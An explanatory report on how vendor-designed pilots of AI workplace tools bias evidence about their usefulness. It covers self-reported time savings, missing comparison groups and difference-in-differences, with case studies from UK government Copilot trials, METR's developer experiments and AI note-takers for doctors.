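# How vendor-designed AI pilots bias evidence about usefulness and safety

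## What a vendor-designed pilot is and how bias enters it

A pilot is a limited, temporary deployment of a tool to inform a decision about wider use. Many public bodies and private firms now run pilots of AI tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts and summarises text inside Word, Outlook and Teams. A vendor is a company that sells such a tool or earns money from installing it, including resellers and consultancies. A pilot is vendor-designed if the vendor chooses the tasks, the participants, the comparison, the outcome measure or which results are made public. These choices help determine the result, and the vendor has the most to gain from a favourable one.

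*From Pilot to Policy*, by the Health Policy Institute of Ohio (HPIO), defined pilots as programmes limited in size or duration and meant for "evaluating or demonstrating effectiveness" before a possible expansion. Evaluating means finding out whether something works, while demonstrating means showing people that it does. A buyer usually wants to evaluate and a seller to demonstrate, and a single project can have both purposes for months before anyone notices that they conflict.

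Four parties usually take part in a pilot. The vendor supplies the tool and often trains the users. The customer provides the staff and decides whether to buy. The users do their ordinary work with the tool and produce most of the data. An evaluator collects and interprets that data. The evaluator may be a university, a polling firm, the customer's own analysts, or the vendor itself.

The result of a pilot affects decisions well beyond how many licences to buy. The UK Department for Work and Pensions wanted evidence from its trial to guide choices about investment, training and policy (*An evaluation of DWP's Microsoft Copilot 365 trial*). In *AI's potential to tackle the UK's productivity puzzle*, Debbie Weinstein (2025), who runs Google's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, presented the results of a training pilot and called on the British government to guarantee AI training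 and tools for all public-sector workers.

Other evidence may not arrive in time to correct the impression left by a misleading pilot. In *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*, the OECD approves of starting small but found few updated reports on how pilots had turned out. It cites European Commission data showing that 58% of nearly 1,500 public-sector AI projects in the EU were still planned, in pilot or in development. The OECD warns that without monitoring, governments may scale up approaches that have already failed.

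Some pilots do not begin with a need that the customer has defined. *Pilots, Promises, And Public Purpose*, by the advisory firm Forrester, describes officials asking whether they should accept the pilots that large vendors pitch to them. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports a similar case in purchasing, where a federal agency bought software for tracking building maintenance and the vendor added a chatbot for which the agency had set no requirement. A customer in that position has not stated in advance what the chatbot should achieve, so the vendor is likely to define success instead.

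### Effects and counterfactuals

In a hypothetical office, 40 case workers answer letters from the public. In March a letter takes them 30 minutes on average. In April the manager gives 20 of them an AI drafting tool, and in May those 20 average 24 minutes, a change of six minutes. The tool's effect is the difference between those 24 minutes and the counterfactual, meaning how long the same 20 people would have taken over the same letters in May without the tool.

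Evaluators can't observe the counterfactual, so they estimate it from a comparison group, either people who don't use the tool or work done without it. The other 20 case workers went from 30 minutes to 27 over the same weeks because a new letter template arrived in April. If the pilot group would have improved by the same amount without the tool, the template accounts for three of the six minutes saved and the tool for the other three.

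Whether that condition holds depends on how the manager picked the 20. Volunteers may be quicker to take up anything new, including the template, in which case comparing them with their colleagues makes the tool look better than it is. In a randomised trial, chance decides who (or which task) gets the tool. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) explains that random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the tool. Groups of 20 can still differ by chance, so a trial also needs enough participants. The guidance also covers a design that suits pilots, in which everyone eventually gets access and chance decides who gets it first. Because the product is digital, it is usually easy to switch on access for some staff and not others.

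### What a seller gains from each choice

A vendor that chooses a pilot's tasks can pick the ones its tool does best. The UK Department for Business and Trade, in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), found the largest time savings in written work, while scheduling and generating images took users longer with Copilot than without. A pilot limited to written work would have made Copilot look better.

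The choice of participants can bias a pilot, because enthusiasts use a tool more and are more forgiving of its faults. Dropping participants selectively can bias the results just as much. The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* recounts an example that the reading specialist Timothy Shanahan gave at a conference. Researchers removed struggling pupils who had not finished a reading programme from the group that received it, but kept the weak readers in the comparison group. The programme group's average rose without anyone reading better.

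*Comparison.* In the office above, a vendor can report six minutes instead of the correct three, without falsifying anything, by leaving out the 20 colleagues who don't have the tool.

A vendor can choose an outcome measure that responds to its product. Makers of teaching programmes often write their own tests, and The Hechinger Report notes that gains on those tests often fail to appear in the general assessments that all pupils sit. Similarly, an office pilot might count the minutes staff spend on a first draft, when the public cares about how soon it gets a correct reply.

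Vendors can bias the evidence by choosing which pilots to publish. If a tool has no effect and its vendor runs ten small pilots, about half will show some improvement by chance. If the vendor publishes only those, the tool will appear to succeed every time. A contract can also stop customers from testing the product themselves. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI start-up whose licence would have barred a law school from any "test or review" of the product. The school negotiated the clause away at the last minute.

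### Sponsorship, fraud and optimism

Education and medicine have enough paired studies to show whether sponsorship is associated with better results. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) compared evaluations of the same school programmes. Average effects were 1.7 times as large in studies that a programme's maker ran or funded as in independent studies. Comparing studies of the same programme addresses the objection that companies fund trials of better products. Wolf and colleagues are less sure of the cause, though they found some evidence that makers withhold disappointing results.

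*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled earlier comparisons of company-sponsored and other studies of drugs and medical devices. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked. If 50 in 100 independent studies favour a product, that ratio implies about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. Yet the sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, and did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives the treatment. A study can therefore do well on these checks and still favour its sponsor. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that the reviewers listed several ways this can happen, from how a sponsor frames the question to "spin" in the conclusions. The ratio can't be used to adjust the results of AI pilots, since an office assistant is not a drug or medical device, but it makes it hard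 to treat sponsorship as a formality.

Little of this requires dishonesty. Rebecca Wolf told The Hechinger Report that there were probably some cases of fraud, but not "across the board"; the makers believe in their products and want a study that makes them look good. She also suspected that they "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away". Some of the bias also comes from convenience, because volunteers are easy to find, surveys are cheap, and usage logs already exist. Ho and colleagues allow that even the law school's clause may have been boilerplate.

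Intent matters for assigning blame and choosing a remedy, but it doesn't change the size of the error. A group of volunteers skews the results equally whether a busy manager or a salesman picked it. Penalties may deter deliberate cheating, but they don't stop a sincere product manager from picking the tasks on which the tool has always impressed people. A plan that sets the measures and the analysis in advance is better protection against that.

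### Degrees of vendor involvement

Vendor involvement is greatest when the vendor runs the study. Google's *AI Works* (2025) reports on a British pilot that Google launched to test short AI training courses for school staff, small businesses and union members. Google recruited participants with partner organisations, and a research firm, Public First, surveyed them and wrote up the results with Google. Three months after the training, 298 participants estimated their weekly time savings by choosing a band, from "No time saved" to "Over 10 hours". The published figure is 122 hours a year. Public First compared this with 100 hours from its own earlier modelling for Google, whereas an evaluator would want a comparison with the hours of similar workers who hadn't taken the training.

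Later accounts made stronger claims than the report did. In the report, workers "estimate" the saving. Weinstein wrote that the pilots "confirmed that AI adoption really does save time". The Star's headline, *Workers could save 122 hours a year by adopting AI* (2025), applied the estimate to workers in general, though it came from 298 trained volunteers and staff.

A vendor can instead pay for research and leave the fieldwork to someone else. Google Cloud commissioned Public First to survey 415 public-sector workers. *AI could be the key*, Iain Burgess's post on Google's blog, announced the result as savings of up to £38 billion a year by 2030. This was a survey, but the same arrangement occurs in pilots, where the sponsor commissions the question and an outside firm puts its name to the answer.

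In some pilots, the customer runs the trial and the vendor supplies part of it, such as the training, the survey or the usage dashboard. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), a trial across the British government, took its usage figures from Microsoft's dashboard. Such a dashboard counts activity, which may not reflect benefit.

A reseller may also write the report. For example, a hospital might hire a firm to write up its pilot when that firm earns a margin on every licence the hospital buys. The firm may look like an outsider because it didn't build the AI, but recommending expansion would raise its income.

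At the far end, the customer evaluates alone. The Department for Business and Trade comes close. Its own staff designed the study, collected diaries from users and wrote the report, and only the usage counts came from Microsoft. They subtracted time that people had spent on outputs they never used, and reported no evidence that the time savings had improved productivity. A vendor would have had little reason to publish that finding. But the department also calls its study "evidence-without-a-counterfactual", and about 70% of the licences went to volunteers. Independent evaluation removes a motive for bias, but it still needs a good comparison group, which a vendor could also provide by running a sound randomised trial.

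### From the reported effect to the true one

The errors can be put into one sum:

reported effect = true effect + reporting error + change that would have happened anyway + selection of tasks and people + mismatch between what is counted and what matters

The true effect here means the tool's effect on what the customer cares about, across all the people and work the decision covers. Suppose the manager of the letter-writing office wants to know how much useful time the tool would free per case worker each day if all 40 had it. The 20 users say 30 minutes.

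The pilot's users answer four letters a day and have become six minutes faster at each, so they actually save 24 minutes a day. The other six of the 30 minutes they reported are reporting error, the gap between what people say and what happened. The template would have saved them 12 minutes a day without the tool, which leaves 12. The users also write more letters than their colleagues. The average across all 40 staff is three letters a day, so the tool would save nine minutes, and selection accounts for the other three. Colleagues spend four minutes correcting the drafts for every nine that the tool saves. The pilot measured time on letters, but the manager cares about useful time, and that mismatch accounts for four minutes. The true effect is therefore five minutes a day (30 − 6 − 12 − 3 − 4 = 5).

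The errors must add up to the full difference between 30 and five, because each error is defined as the difference between one figure and the next. A real evaluator would still have to measure every step.

Every term can also be negative. Users may overlook small savings, or hide them for fear of losing their jobs. A run of harder letters would have slowed everyone down and hidden part of the tool's effect. Participants can be less likely than average to benefit. Those in Google's pilot, for example, began with less confidence in AI than other workers in their sectors. A measure can also miss benefits. The Department for Business and Trade counted as a loss all the time people spent on tasks they did only because they had Copilot, even if the tasks were worth doing. The true effect is negative when a tool slows people down. Errors of opposite sign may cancel, so a badly designed pilot can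 still give roughly the right answer.

A tool tested in a biased pilot may still be useful. In Google's pilot, the share of participants using AI at least a few times a week rose from 37% before the training to 71% three months after it. Over a similar period, Public First's polls of British workers in general found use of generative AI at work rising from 28% to 34%. The two measures differ, and the keenest participants may have been the most likely to answer the last survey, but background growth looks too small to explain the whole rise, so the courses probably did get people using AI. These figures don't measure how much time people saved, which is often what matters to a buyer. Over 220 working days, the office's reported saving of 30 minutes a day comes to 110 hours a year for each case worker, while its true saving of five minutes a day comes to about 18. A licence could be worth buying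 at either figure, but it would be worth less at the lower one.

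## Self-reported time savings

Many published figures for the minutes that AI assistants save come from asking their users. In the letter-writing office, users overstated their saving by six minutes a day, an error we can see only because the example gives the true saving. An evaluator who has only the users' answers can't tell how much of each answer is error.

### How an answer becomes 26 minutes a day

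The Government Digital Service organised the British government's trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, collected the data and wrote the report. From the end of September to the end of December 2024, twelve departments and other public bodies gave licences to 20,000 staff. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 of them answered a survey that asked how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They chose from bands ranging from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour".

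The analysts converted each band to minutes using its midpoint, except for the top band, which has no midpoint and which they set at 60. The average saving was 26 minutes a day, or about 95 hours over 220 working days. The Government Digital Service put the yearly saving at 13 days.

The form had no band for time lost. Suppose one person loses 20 minutes a day by using Copilot, a second saves nothing and a third saves 40 minutes. The true average saving is 6.7 minutes. The first two people can only tick the bottom band. If that band counts as zero and the third person's answer counts as 40, the recorded average is about 13 minutes, twice the true figure, even though all three answered as honestly as the form allowed. Counting the bottom band at its midpoint, 2.5 minutes, raises the average to 15.

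The top of the scale, by contrast, understates savings, because someone who saves two hours counts as saving one. The lack of a band for lost time also cannot explain most of the 26 minutes, because only 17% of users noticed no clear saving. If every one of them had actually lost 20 minutes a day, the average would fall by three or four minutes. Whether the other 83% were right matters much more. If Copilot slowed some of them down without their noticing, they would still have ticked a positive band, and adding negative bands to the form would not have caught the mistake.

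The Government Digital Service labelled the savings as self-reported and advised reading them alongside other research on the value of such figures. It also could not establish how people had spent the time they saved. The summary of its report is less careful and states that participants "saved an average of 26 minutes a day". Microsoft's article about the trial called it a "user perception study" but equated the savings to giving 1,130 civil servants a year back. That number matches a saving of 13 days for each of the 20,000 licence holders, although nearly 13,000 of them had not answered the survey.

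### The diaries at the Department for Business and Trade

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) took part in the same trial, but its own evaluators asked more searching questions. Licence holders kept a diary for a week in November 2024, listing every task for which they used Copilot. For each task, they entered how many hours it took and how many they would have expected it to take without Copilot. They also stated whether they had used the output and whether they would have done the task that week without a licence. DBT analysed 300 diaries containing 1,424 tasks.

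Those last two questions greatly affect the result. The raw saving is the expected time minus the time taken. Suppose a press officer spends 15 minutes brainstorming campaign slogans with Copilot, and thinks the job would have taken two hours without it. The raw saving is an hour and three-quarters. But if the officer discards the slogans, or would not have brainstormed at all without Copilot, DBT's rule replaces the saving with a loss of 15 minutes. This is about right for discarded work, since the officer has spent the 15 minutes and still has to do the job by hand, but it can be too harsh for extra tasks.

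DBT published the averages at each stage. In hours saved per task, from the largest overall drop to the smallest, they were:

| Task | Raw saving | Unused outputs counted as losses | Extra tasks counted as losses too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Research summaries | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
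| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Drafting | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Brainstorming had the largest raw time saving of any task, but three-quarters of it disappeared after adjustment. Creating images went from saving an hour and a half to losing half an hour, mostly because people didn't use the images. The saving from editing shrank, almost entirely because people were editing things they would otherwise have left alone. The saving from drafting hardly changed.

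Weighting each task's average saving by how often the task appears in the diaries gives a rough total of about 56 minutes per diary per working day before the adjustments and about 24 after. Adjusting for the answers to two extra questions removed more than half of the reported benefit.

The lower total is close to the 26 minutes from the wider survey, but this is weak confirmation. DBT warns that its findings are not comparable with those of other departments, and both figures depend on users' guesses about how long their work would have taken without Copilot. The adjustments correct for what people did with the output, but not for errors in those guesses.

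DBT knew this and tried to check the diaries by watching people work. Its researchers gave invented tasks to 11 staff, six with Copilot and five without, and timed them from recordings. An analyst who didn't know which results came from Copilot users scored the work from 1 to 5. Copilot users summarised two reports in under 13 minutes on average, against nearly 42 for the others, and their summaries were more accurate (4 against 2.5). Both groups took about seven and a half minutes on emails. In Excel, Copilot users analysed data more slowly (25 minutes against 20.5) and less accurately (1.5 against 2.7). They made a PowerPoint slide faster (11 minutes against 18.5), but less accurately (1.5 against 5).

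DBT concluded that the sessions showed similar trends to the diaries, and that bias had probably had little effect on the time savings. That reading is generous, because only the summary and email results fit the diaries. People took longer with Copilot in Excel, although users reported saving 0.6 hours on data analysis, and DBT itself notes that the PowerPoint result also conflicts with the diaries. The sessions also had too few participants to show whether the diaries were accurate. Only two people wrote summaries without Copilot, so one slow reader could have produced much of the 29-minute gap.

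### A trial that measured belief and time

Measuring how far people misjudge their time savings requires both their estimates and a sound measurement of the same work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) collected both for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They work at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR designed the trial, paid the participants and wrote up the results.

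The participants were 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which took about two hours each. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. Because they had defined the tasks before the toss, access to AI couldn't inflate the result by changing what counted as a task. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

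The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated a 20% reduction. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

At the measured slowdown, a task that takes 60 minutes without AI takes 71 minutes with it. A programmer who thinks AI cut the time by 20% must therefore believe that the task would have taken 89 minutes without it, an overestimate of 29 minutes.

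A check within the study supports the explanation that the programmers knew how long they had worked but misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. The measured slowdown came from the programmers' own records of their working time. For a subset of tasks, Becker and colleagues compared those records with screen recordings, and found a slowdown of 24% from the records and 25% from the recordings. The programmers could also tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). Answering a survey question about time saved requires estimating both how long the work took and how long it would have taken without AI.

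The slowdown finding is out of date. It applied to early-2025 tools and to experts working in code they knew very well, and even then other settings gave different results. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which Google tested its own internal tools on 96 of its own engineers. It reports a time saving of about 21% on a complex task, with a wide margin of error.

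METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Programmers who returned from the first trial were 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones were 4% faster, although both margins of error included zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many of the programmers who valued AI most refused to take part or withheld the tasks they least wanted to do without it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the first trial, from 2025, is poor evidence about whether AI slows programmers down today.

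The gap between belief and measurement matters more, because it probably arises from users never seeing the same task done without the tool, which would still be true with a better model. An ordinary pilot that relied on these programmers' exit survey would have reported a 20% time saving, and nothing in the survey would have shown that they had actually taken longer. But the estimate of the gap's size comes from 16 people, and in 2026 METR knew of no other study that had surveyed people and run a field experiment on them using the same measure. That is too little evidence to justify subtracting 40 points from every self-report, though accepting self-reports unchanged would be just as arbitrary.

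### Why the estimates go wrong

A user does each task once, so someone who has written a letter with Copilot has to estimate the time saved by comparing it with older letters, which may have been harder or easier. Over a three-month pilot, users' memory of working without Copilot also fades.

People may also overstate time savings by counting work they wouldn't have done without AI. In early 2026 METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. The median estimate of the gain in speed from AI was threefold, while the median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, since a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand and wasn't very important. At a threefold speed-up,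 eight hours of work with AI would have taken 24 without it, an apparent saving of 16 hours in an eight-hour day, but nobody would have spent those 24 hours. Much of the "saving" is on work that people took on only because AI had made it quick, the problem that DBT's question about extra tasks was meant to catch.

Small changes in wording also affect the answers. METR asked about value both as the time the same value would have taken without AI and as a fraction of the value produced. The two versions should have given roughly equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably.

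Another likely cause is that people mistake reduced effort for saved time. One of the programmers in the 2025 trial told Becker and colleagues that work with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor. They may have valued easier work even if it took no less time. An employer might pay for that benefit, but it is a mistake to count it as time saved in a business case.

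Users may also report larger savings to please whoever is asking or to keep the tool. The Government Digital Service surveyed users as its trial was ending, and 82% did not want to go back to working without Copilot. Staff who were losing their licences told DBT's interviewers they were disappointed. Neither evaluation can show whether these motives affected the answers. They need not lead to lying, since a user who likes the tool can honestly pick the higher of two plausible bands. METR's programmers had much less reason to exaggerate, because no employer was using their answers to decide whether to buy licences. They still mistook a slowdown for a speedup, so removing the incentive would not be enough to make estimates accurate.

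### Three ways of asking about ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) drew on a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies that use its products. OpenAI ran the survey, supplied the usage data and published the results. Users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, attributed savings of 40 to 60 minutes "per active day" to AI. This counts only the days on which a person uses ChatGPT, so someone who saves 50 minutes on each of two days a week saves an average of 20 minutes per working day. OpenAI's list of key findings omits "active" and gives the figure as 40 to 60 minutes "per day". The answer bands ran from zero to more than ten hours saved a week, so respondents again could not report losing time.

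Employees reported a larger time saving in Pennsylvania's year-long pilot of ChatGPT Enterprise, which had 175 participants. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that, in the exit survey, employees estimated that they used ChatGPT for 35 minutes a day and saved 95 minutes a day. The state wrote the report, and nearly all of the data came from surveys and focus groups. OpenAI led some of the training, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University advised. Spotlight PA (2025) reported that the state paid $108,000 for licences, training and support.

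Taken literally, those two figures mean that 35 minutes with ChatGPT replaced 130 minutes of work, and that the average user saved about a fifth of the working day. This is possible for some tasks, but the same employees reported having to adjust ChatGPT's output throughout the pilot. If they did any of that editing outside ChatGPT, a 95-minute saving would mean the work would otherwise have taken more than 130 minutes. It's also unclear whether the average covers every working day or only the days when employees used ChatGPT. Carnegie Mellon University's *Shapiro Unveils AI Pilot Program Results at Carnegie Mellon* described the saving as 95 minutes a day "while using the tool", and 48% of participants were sporadic users.

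The state's report warned that the participants were volunteers who did not represent the workforce, and that people who gave up on ChatGPT had probably ignored the surveys. A later announcement by the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania was less frank about the pilot's limits. It said the pilot had "demonstrated clear benefits" and that 175 employees had reported saving an average of 95 minutes a day, although only 136 had given the state any direct feedback. The NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer's Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reported savings of 30 to 60 minutes or more from a similar pilot in North Carolina. The true savings may differ because the offices do, but differences in the questions could account for much of the gap.

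For *Estimating AI productivity gains* (2025), Anthropic used its own model, Claude, instead of users to estimate how long tasks in people's conversations with Claude would have taken without AI. Unlike users, Claude has no licence to lose if the savings look small, and it can apply one standard to far more conversations than any survey could cover. But its estimates are also guesses, based on less information than the user has about the job and the person doing it. Anthropic acknowledged that because Claude has only the conversation to work from, its estimates leave out the time people later spend checking and correcting the result. Anthropic is also still a vendor measuring its own product, and it used that product to do the measuring. The method is useful for comparing kinds of task, but much less useful for deciding how many hours an office has gained.

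### When self-reports are worth having

Self-reports contain some information. In OpenAI's survey, workers who claimed to save more than ten hours a week had used eight times as many credits, OpenAI's measure of consumption, as those who claimed to save nothing. The reports could still be inaccurate, because people who use a tool heavily may infer that it saves them time even when it doesn't. METR's programmers used AI on most of the tasks where they could, although it was slowing them down.

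Usage logs can also reveal implausible answers. According to Microsoft's dashboard, DBT's licence holders averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day. At that rate, saving 26 minutes a day would require saving nearly 23 minutes per action, which is believable for a meeting summary but not for an email, for which DBT's diarists reported saving about 12 minutes. People who answered the government-wide survey probably used Copilot more often, since 39% reported using it several times a day. Linking each person's answer to their usage could show whether the reported savings are plausible, but DBT had no usage data on individuals.

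METR defends surveys despite having done the most to discredit them. They are cheap, cover many kinds of work, and can be repeated inside companies that would never agree to an experiment. AI developers already survey their own staff for their system cards. METR also notes that surveys have tended to show larger gains than experiments, perhaps partly because most of the experiments used older tools. In METR's second experiment, between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. An experiment understates the benefit when the people and tasks with the most to gain stay out, so a survey is worth having alongside it, even though the survey probably overstates the benefit.

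The largest reported gains are the least reliable. Seven respondents to METR's survey claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR examined public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made them more accurate, but they may have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less. METR also suggests asking managers about their staff's gains. Managers see what a team produces, but the experts' forecasts in the 2025 trial are a reason not to assume that people further from the work judge it better.

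The most reliable self-report in any of these studies was how long a person had just spent on a particular task. The same programmers reported their times on tasks where they could use AI and on tasks randomly chosen to exclude it, so nobody had to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. An office could do the same with little effort. Instead of asking the 20 users how much time the drafting tool saves them, the manager could randomly choose which letters each of them writes with it and have them note when they start and finish every letter. Even this has become harder for some work. Programmers in METR's second trial often did something else while an AI agent worked in the background, and found it difficult to report how long the task had taken them.

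## Missing and weak comparison groups

Timing the work avoids the errors in users' guesses, but it can't show how long the work would have taken without the tool. In April 2024 Sutter Health, a group of hospitals and clinics in northern California, gave 100 clinicians Abridge's AI note-taker, which listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note for the clinician to correct. According to HIT Consultant (2025), the average time spent on notes fell from 6.2 minutes per appointment to 5.3, a drop of about 15%.

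*Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* had no comparison group, because all 100 clinicians in the study had the software. They were also not typical clinicians, since the paper reports that Sutter selected them specially and included clinical leaders and enthusiasts for medical computing.

### What else changes during a pilot

A clinic's work changes with the season. It may see complicated chest infections in January and routine check-ups in June, and simpler visits need shorter notes. If a pilot compares January without the software to June with it, the easier caseload will look like an effect of the software.

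Participants also get training and attention. *Beating Burnout* (2024), a white paper from Children's Hospital Los Angeles, describes a pilot of Nabla's AI note-taker. Nabla's staff answered questions online from 7am to 7pm, held office hours twice every weekday and sat with doctors during patient visits to fix problems. The hospital measured burnout before and after the pilot. The support from Nabla's staff might have made the doctors' jobs easier even without the note-taker, and a hospital that buys licences for thousands of staff is unlikely to get as much of it.

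Novelty can bias a pilot's results in either direction, because people try a new tool more often in its first weeks but are still learning how to use it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tracked office workers who received Microsoft 365 Copilot. The share using it in a given week peaked at 55% when they first got access and settled at around 37% in the last two months of the study, so a one-month pilot would have overestimated longer-term use.

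The last problem is that managers often look for a new tool when things are going unusually badly. Suppose the letter-writing office normally takes 30 minutes per letter, but in March half the staff are ill and the average rises to 40. The manager brings in a drafting tool in April, the staff recover, and the average returns to 30. In a before-and-after comparison, the tool would appear to save ten minutes per letter, as would any other change made that month. Statisticians call this return to normal after an unusual period regression to the mean.

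### Difference-in-differences

An evaluator who has a comparison group, and measurements of both groups from before the pilot, can subtract the changes that affected everyone. The calculation is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (tool after − tool before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

In an invented example, case workers who get a drafting tool take 28 minutes a letter before the pilot and 21 during it, while colleagues without it go from 32 to 29. The effect is (21 − 28) − (29 − 32) = −7 + 3 = −4, a saving of four minutes a letter. Looking only at the tool's users gives a saving of seven minutes, which includes the three that their colleagues saved without the tool. Comparing the two groups only during the pilot gives eight, because the users were already four minutes faster before they had the tool.

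Difference-in-differences is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That condition fails if the manager gives a useless tool to a team that has just had an unusually bad month. Suppose the team's task time falls from 40 minutes to 28 as it recovers and a new template speeds everyone up, while a neighbouring team that had an ordinary month goes from 30 to 28. The method gives (28 − 40) − (28 − 30) = −10, a ten-minute saving from a tool that did nothing. An evaluator can look for this problem by checking whether the two groups moved together over several earlier months, which requires more than one "before" measurement.

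Comparison groups do improve without the tool in real trials. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* summarises a trial at the hospitals of the University of California, Los Angeles. Doctors given Nabla cut their writing time by 41 seconds a note, but doctors with no AI note-taker cut theirs by 18 seconds over the same weeks. A before-and-after pilot would have credited Nabla with all 41 seconds instead of the 23-second difference, overstating its effect by almost 80%. If Sutter's clinicians would also have sped up by 18 seconds without Abridge, then Abridge did not cause a third of their 54-second saving.

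### How much each kind of comparison fixes

A pilot with no comparison group leaves all of these explanations open. A better design compares users with similar colleagues, such as people of the same grade in the same team. This accounts for the season and new templates, but similar colleagues can still differ in enthusiasm or skill. Statistical adjustment goes further by estimating how much of the gap comes from age, job, experience and other measured differences. It can't adjust for what nobody measured, and poor measurements can make the estimate worse. Randomisation is the strongest design because it also balances unmeasured differences.

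Comparing tasks done with and without an AI tool has the same weakness as comparing people who do and don't use it, because the two groups may differ in other ways. In a study of Microsoft's note-taker, DAX, in Stanford's emergency department, doctors decided at each visit whether to switch it on (*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*). If they left it off when a patient was very sick, the visits without DAX would have needed longer notes anyway.

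If only the tool's users get a week of coaching, even a randomised trial measures the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. That may be what the buyer wants to know, provided the coaching continues after the trial.

### The Department for Work and Pensions

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used a design from the middle of this scale, a matched comparison group with statistical adjustment. Between October 2024 and March 2025 it gave Copilot licences to 3,549 head-office staff, first come, first served, often on the recommendation of a manager or colleague. It then surveyed the users and a sample of staff without licences, chosen to resemble them in grade and business area (DWP, 2026). Replies came from 1,716 users (48%) and 2,535 non-users (27%). The department's own economists and social researchers wrote the report, following an analysis plan they had fixed before collecting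 any data.

DWP's design improves on the cross-government survey and the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, neither of which had a comparison group. Both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information, so the main result doesn't depend on users guessing how long the work would have taken without Copilot. It still depends on people accurately estimating how long they spent on each task.

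Users reported spending 10 minutes less than non-users. Adjusting for business area, grade, gender, age, job and health widened the gap only slightly, to 11 or 12 minutes. Adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19 minutes, the figure DWP published.

DWP argues that people who are keen on AI spend longer on these tasks anyway, perhaps because they like experimenting, so without Copilot the users would have been slower than the comparison group. That is possible, but DWP asked users about their initial interest only after they had been using Copilot for months, and it concedes that the experience may have influenced their answers. If people who came to like Copilot overestimated how keen they had been, DWP's adjustment for interest overstates how long they would have taken without it, and so exaggerates the time saved. Almost half of the published figure depends on whether that adjustment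 is right. A short survey before the trial would have recorded people's interest before Copilot could affect it, along with their working times, which would have allowed a difference-in-differences analysis.

The 19 minutes is an average per task, not a daily total. The gaps for the eight tasks range from nine minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information, and they add up to 155 minutes for someone who does all eight every day. Yet only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour a day. The gap for scheduling meetings was 19 minutes, although the business department's diaries showed no saving on scheduling. Gaps that large on tasks where Copilot does little suggest that users and non-users differed in other ways, or answered the questions differently.

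None of this appeared in the news coverage. Markson (2026) reported in *Copilot trial*, an article for Civil Service World, that staff "saved 19 minutes per day on average", which was close to the wording of DWP's own summary. The article also quoted Microsoft's UK chief executive on the benefits.

### AI note-takers for doctors

Hospitals have tested AI note-takers in randomised trials, so the vendors' figures for these products can be compared with better ones. Microsoft (2025) advertised that DAX saved clinicians five minutes per visit, based on its own survey of 879 users. *Improving clinician well‑being and patient experience*, from Nuance, the Microsoft subsidiary that developed DAX, claimed seven minutes. Nabla announced that clinicians at Denver Health had reported typing 40% less per visit in an eight-week pilot, and the French text on its website promises two hours saved per day.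 Abridge advertises savings of 30 minutes a day across more than 800 clinicians.

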